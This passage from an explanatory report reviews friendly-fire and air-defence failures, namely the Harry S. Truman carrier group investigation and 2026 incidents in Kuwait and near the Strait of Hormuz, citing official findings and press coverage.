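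The investigators put much of the blame on a lack of joint training. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the cruiser's crew did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. The cruiser was responsible for the group's air defence, but it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's air strikes.

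The Navy replaced the commanding officer in January 2025. It found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use. It also started 15 training initiatives. Officials said work on the software was still under way.

### Kuwait, 2026

Both kinds of error occurred in Kuwait within about a day during the American war with Iran. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit the port of Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers. Radar had not detected the drone and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report described in *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (Inquisitr, 2026). Faster approval to fire would not have helped, because there was no radar track to fire on.

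The next morning, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, although CENTCOM's phrase suggests a missile battery.

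*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) describes data compiled by the Congressional Research Service that also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. Neither country appears to have published an inquiry explaining how the mistake happened or how long the Kuwaitis had to decide. On 4 December, another American aircraft mistakenly targeted a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the F-16's pilot had to eject, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).
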